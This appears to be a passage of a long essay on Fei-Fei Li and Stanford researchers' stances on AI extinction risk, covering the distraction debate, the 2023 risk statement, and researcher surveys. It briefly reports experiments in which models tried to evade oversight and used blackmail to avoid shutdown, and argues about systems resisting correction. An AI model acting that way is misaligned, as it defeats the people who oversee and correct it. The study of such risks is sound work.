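The passage about unobserved risks goes further than a call for evidence, because it allows lawmakers to act on analysis before any harm has occurred. By putting her name to it, Li made a real concession to people who worry about extinction. But a joint report, like a signature, doesn't show each person's priorities, and Li's later interviews suggest that hers stayed the same.

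### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

By August 2026 Li had become more critical of the warnings, though three years earlier she had said that people should discuss the subject. In the Bloomberg interview, according to 小小, she criticized Silicon Valley's stories about human extinction and machines ruling people, without naming any company or executive. She thought these stories distracted from real policy work, and that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is good for humanity is dangerous.

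Manning made a similar complaint in 2023, and it is common elsewhere. On the day Li met Hinton in Toronto, Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called existential fear a distraction from data protection, bias and human oversight. After the warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

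The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with.

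This is good evidence that the public can hold more than one fear about AI at a time. It is weaker evidence about politics, because survey participants can say they are worried about everything, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Participants also saw only a few headlines, which is much less exposure than months of news coverage.

In his December 2023 post *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Erich Grunewald examined new policies, internet searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, funding for groups that work on present harms, and parallels from environmentalism. The post appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. Grunewald found some reason to think that the surge of interest in extinction had not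 reduced attention or money for present harms, though he considered no single piece of evidence conclusive.

The main difficulty is that ChatGPT increased interest in everything about AI at once, so attention to bias could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. Grunewald had no comparison case without that talk, and his data end in 2023.

Li's version of the claim, about policy work, therefore remains mostly untested. California's record is some evidence against it. The legislature that passed SB 1047 in 2024 also passed several bills on deepfakes, and Newsom signed those in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. One state in one year can't settle the question, but if distraction were severe, it should have shown up there. The remedies also overlap, because outside evaluators and incident reports can uncover a biased model as well as one that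 doesn't follow instructions.

### After the September 2026 warnings

Li responded to the new warnings on Bloomberg TV on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's essay. According to 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, she said that existential risk from AI ultimately depends on how people choose to develop, govern and use it, and compared AI to electricity, steam engines and modern transport. She said that a company's own researchers can assess a particular model, but that independent bodies and universities should set benchmarks, with industry and government sharing responsibility. Earlier that day, President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that AI's threat to human existence was a hoax. Li's position was much closer to Amodei's than to Trump's, since Amodei also wanted outsiders to examine the models. But Amodei and Altman also wanted development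 to slow down, while Li emphasized who should assess the models.

She also said that people must keep control. People who fear loss of control agree, but they want to know how to keep it. Li came closer to addressing this when she said that, as AI moves into the physical world, the industry has to work out how to evaluate increasingly capable systems and tell whether they behave as intended. Evaluation is necessary because it can reveal that a system has stopped following instructions, but people must also be able to correct the system.

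Her list of present harms has changed a little. In an October interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin, translated in 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she repeated her point from 2024 that higher productivity doesn't automatically bring shared prosperity, and said it pained her that teachers were being left behind. She has also spoken more about agency, meaning people's ability and motivation to direct their own lives. In *李飞飞：对年轻一代而言，AI最大的风险是剥夺自主性*, 张 (2026) reports that she said the worst outcome for young people would be for AI to take away their agency, and that leaders in the field shouldn't talk as though AI will replace people.

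AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on November 16 and made Li its chief scientist, according to *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026). She now helps lead a company that profits when others build more AI, though she made most of her arguments against alarm years earlier.

Soon afterwards, on a podcast released on 1 December, she told the biographer Walter Isaacson that it was unrealistic to expect AI to stay out of war, because people have always fought with whatever tools they had. She called AI a double-edged sword, sometimes necessary to defend peace and sometimes in need of control. In the same conversation, translated in 钛媒体's *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水*, she refused to call the present either a pure utopia or a complete doomsday.

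Li's remarks about war contrast less sharply with her 2018 position than Gioino suggests. She said that year that working to weaponize AI was deeply against her principles, but she had also privately backed Google's contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, while urging colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement. In the later remarks, she predicted that armies will use AI but did not agree to help them, and she declined to take a side when Isaacson asked whether technology companies should work with the military.

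War is a hard case for human-centered AI even if the machines do exactly what their users intend. If a tool's values are those of its users, a weapon's values are those of whichever army has it, and it is very difficult to hold a government at war responsible.

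## The Stanford faculty who signed, and how widely their view is shared

Some of Li's Stanford colleagues put their names to the claim that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the whole world's attention. At least seven people with Stanford titles signed the 2023 statement, including the chair of the computer science department. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives their titles as follows:

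| Signatory | Title on the list | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mehran Sahami | Professor and Chair of Computer Science | Machine learning, computer science education |
| Jean-Claude Latombe | Professor (Emeritus) of Computer Science | Robotics |
| Diyi Yang | Assistant Professor | Language processing |
| Peter Norvig | Education Fellow | AI |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Professor and Senior Fellow, HAI | Economics of technology |
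| Martin Hellman | Professor Emeritus of Electrical Engineering | Cryptography |
| Stephen Luby | Professor of Medicine (Infectious Diseases) | Epidemiology |

Of the Stanford signatories, Yang most clearly belongs to SAIL. She works in the same language-processing group as Manning, so close colleagues disagree about extinction risk. Latombe's field, robotics, is one of the lab's traditional subjects. Norvig ran research at Google for years and wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell. Brynjolfsson, Hellman and Luby come from other parts of the university, and the Center for AI Safety lists Brynjolfsson and Hellman under "Other Notable Figures" instead of AI scientists.

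Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Stanford law professor, signed as president of the Carnegie Endowment. Two years later he and Li helped lead the group that produced California's report on frontier AI, so signing evidently didn't keep him from working with someone who had different priorities.

### Why they might have signed

The list gives no reasons, but other work by some of the seven suggests why they signed. The 2020 edition of Norvig and Russell's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, warns that a machine with the wrong objective will do harm, and more harm if it is more intelligent. This is the racing-game problem applied to stronger systems. Russell has made the argument at length elsewhere and may have written the passage, but Norvig put his name to the book three years before he signed the statement.

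The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the Stanford signatories include an expert on each of those two threats. Luby has helped lead the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which covers both as well as AI. Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, has argued for decades that nuclear deterrence is riskier than people assume, because even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. Someone who reasons this way can call a disaster a priority without considering it likely.

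The case for the statement depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which the statement leaves out. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. At Ng's 1 in 10 million, the figure is 800. The case also depends on whether work done now would reduce the risk, which Ng doubted in 2015.

Brynjolfsson's best-known warning about AI is closer to Manning's. He has argued that machines built to imitate workers weaken the workers' bargaining power and make them dependent on whoever controls the technology. He also signed the statement, which is slight evidence that a person can take both dangers seriously.

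Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's HAI, had made a fuller argument in a seminar there the year before. Developers normally release a system, see what goes wrong and fix it, but Gates argued that they may get only one try with a system capable enough to resist correction.

Gates granted that no system in 2022 behaved like this, but that is now out of date. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a panel at Davos in January, Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had since seen models try to evade oversight and use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He was speaking largely of experiments, so this doesn't show that a model could succeed against people outside a laboratory. But the step in Gates's argument is now much harder to call pure speculation.

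### What a signature leaves open

The seven signers endorsed a priority, but not any particular probability, date or policy. Their signatures may not even show that they believed in the risk of extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, also signed, but wrote two days after the statement came out that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI was about as serious as pandemics and nuclear war.

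Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, worried about lesser catastrophes because AI and robots affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to what he calls class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. But he concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." Any of the seven Stanford signatories could have read the statement as he did.

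In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies agreed that there was "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of slowing AI development. They did not say how likely loss of control is, or whether it would end in extinction.

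### Manning's quiet majority

Neither list shows how common these views are, because nobody counted the people who declined to sign. According to Ng's summary in *Existential Risk?*, Manning claimed in June 2023, a few days after the extinction statement, that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" that is busy building useful software. Manning said this majority doesn't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd" and believes that people can mitigate the risks.

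Gates's research gives this some support. In February and March 2022, before the seminar, Gates interviewed 86 researchers who had papers at one of two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation did not mention danger, to avoid attracting people who were already worried. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want.

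Gates then put the argument to them in two parts. Many agreed that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended, partly because they had seen this happen in current systems. They were much less willing to accept that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Some said designers wouldn't build systems that way, others said people could physically stop them, and several thought misuse was the bigger problem.

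Most of these researchers were quiet about extinction, but many had apparently never thought about it, so their silence doesn't mean they had considered the argument and rejected it. Gates also found that most had not thought about what AI would be like in 50 years, and noted that their profession gives them little incentive to.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a much larger sample in 2023. They got replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. In one question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.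 Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

Manning was right if he meant that most researchers don't expect a catastrophe, but these answers contradict him if he meant that the quiet majority thinks the risk is negligible. Half of the respondents said 5% or more, which is at least 500,000 times Ng's estimate, though his covered a narrower event. Gates cites a 2016 survey in which the median researcher also gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so the newer answers weren't a reaction to ChatGPT.

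Two AI researchers have questioned how far such numbers can be trusted. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she had ignored an invitation to take part. She suspected that the people who reply tend to be more junior, or keen to have their voices heard. Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

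The survey supports Dietterich's view. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause such an outcome. The 5% is better read as a sign that respondents thought the outcome unlikely but wouldn't rule it out than as a measurement of the risk.

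Mitchell's worry about who replies is also reasonable, since self-selection can change the result a lot. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Researchers who answer a general survey about AI are far less self-selected than that audience. But because 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond, the true median could well be lower than 5%.

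A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, without asking for probabilities. The team's Responsible AI UK article is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team complaining that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views among researchers, which is very close to what Manning had said.

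The London and AI Impacts results conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name disinformation as their single greatest worry. The London survey is the better test of what researchers care about most, and its results support Manning on that question, but it can't show that they consider extinction impossible.

### Surveys from 2026

Both surveys are now old, given how much AI has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a new one, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Respondents could favor that because of jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction, and worried people may again have been more likely to reply. But the result is hard to reconcile with a quiet majority that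 is content to keep building and trusts that the risks are manageable. Either many researchers have changed their minds since 2023 or they were never as confident as Manning thought.

Expert forecasts suggest a possible reason for the change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population about five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything that bad could happen.

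Other studies use the word "catastrophe" for much less. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a panel of 272 specialists from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within about five years. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. A single very bad cyberattack could cause losses that large. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, so its answers are weak evidence of whether AI researchers fear extinction.

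### Between the camps

Yejin Choi, who works on language and common sense in AI and joined Stanford in 2025, holds a different view from both Manning and the signatories. At Davos she brought up the best-known extinction story, in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone to make one more. She called the situation silly but treated it as a real design problem. She proposed training AI from the start to understand human norms and values, and building everything else on top of that.

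On the same panel, Bengio asked what would happen if such a system understood human values but had learned to optimize for something slightly different. Choi replied that this problem comes from training a system on a single reward. She said people have many goals and give some of them up out of respect for others, so an AI should learn to make the same trade-offs and seek advice when the right answer is unclear.

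Her reply would probably answer the paper-clip example, but it is less convincing against Bengio's more general point. A system that balances many goals can still balance them wrongly, and it may fail to detect that a case is unclear. Claude models made roughly that mistake in the security tests of 2026, when they discounted signs that their targets were real. Choi also wants AI to keep learning after its release. Bengio objected that earlier safety tests might then no longer apply. She replied only that she hoped an AI trained correctly from the start would keep following human norms.

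The research of two other SAIL faculty members, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, doesn't show what they think about existential risk. Liang has built public tests for comparing language models, and Guestrin, the lab's current director, helped invent a well-known method for explaining a model's individual predictions. The tests and the method would both help people keep control of AI, but they would be just as useful to someone who cared only about bias.

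Stanford also hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project run from HAI that recruits a new panel of experts every five years to assess the field. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12, which included Norvig (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Eric Horvitz, who proposed the project, and Sheila McIlraith, who chairs its oversight committee, both signed the 2023 statement.

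*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions, one of which is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Two months earlier, Ng had said that warnings of existential risk were much more science fiction than science. The panel doesn't specify which risks it means, though, and in the same sentence it calls for more attention to existing ethical concerns. None of the 12 conclusions mentions extinction. The closest names cybersecurity as an area where people might abuse powerful AI systems and where the systems might themselves cause harm.

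The panel thinks shortages of data and computing power are making it harder to keep building larger models, and it expects more progress from better algorithms and from giving models longer to reason. It doesn't conclude that progress will slow. It notes that few people predicted in 2021 where AI would be now, and says that if the pace holds, the next five years should be just as surprising.
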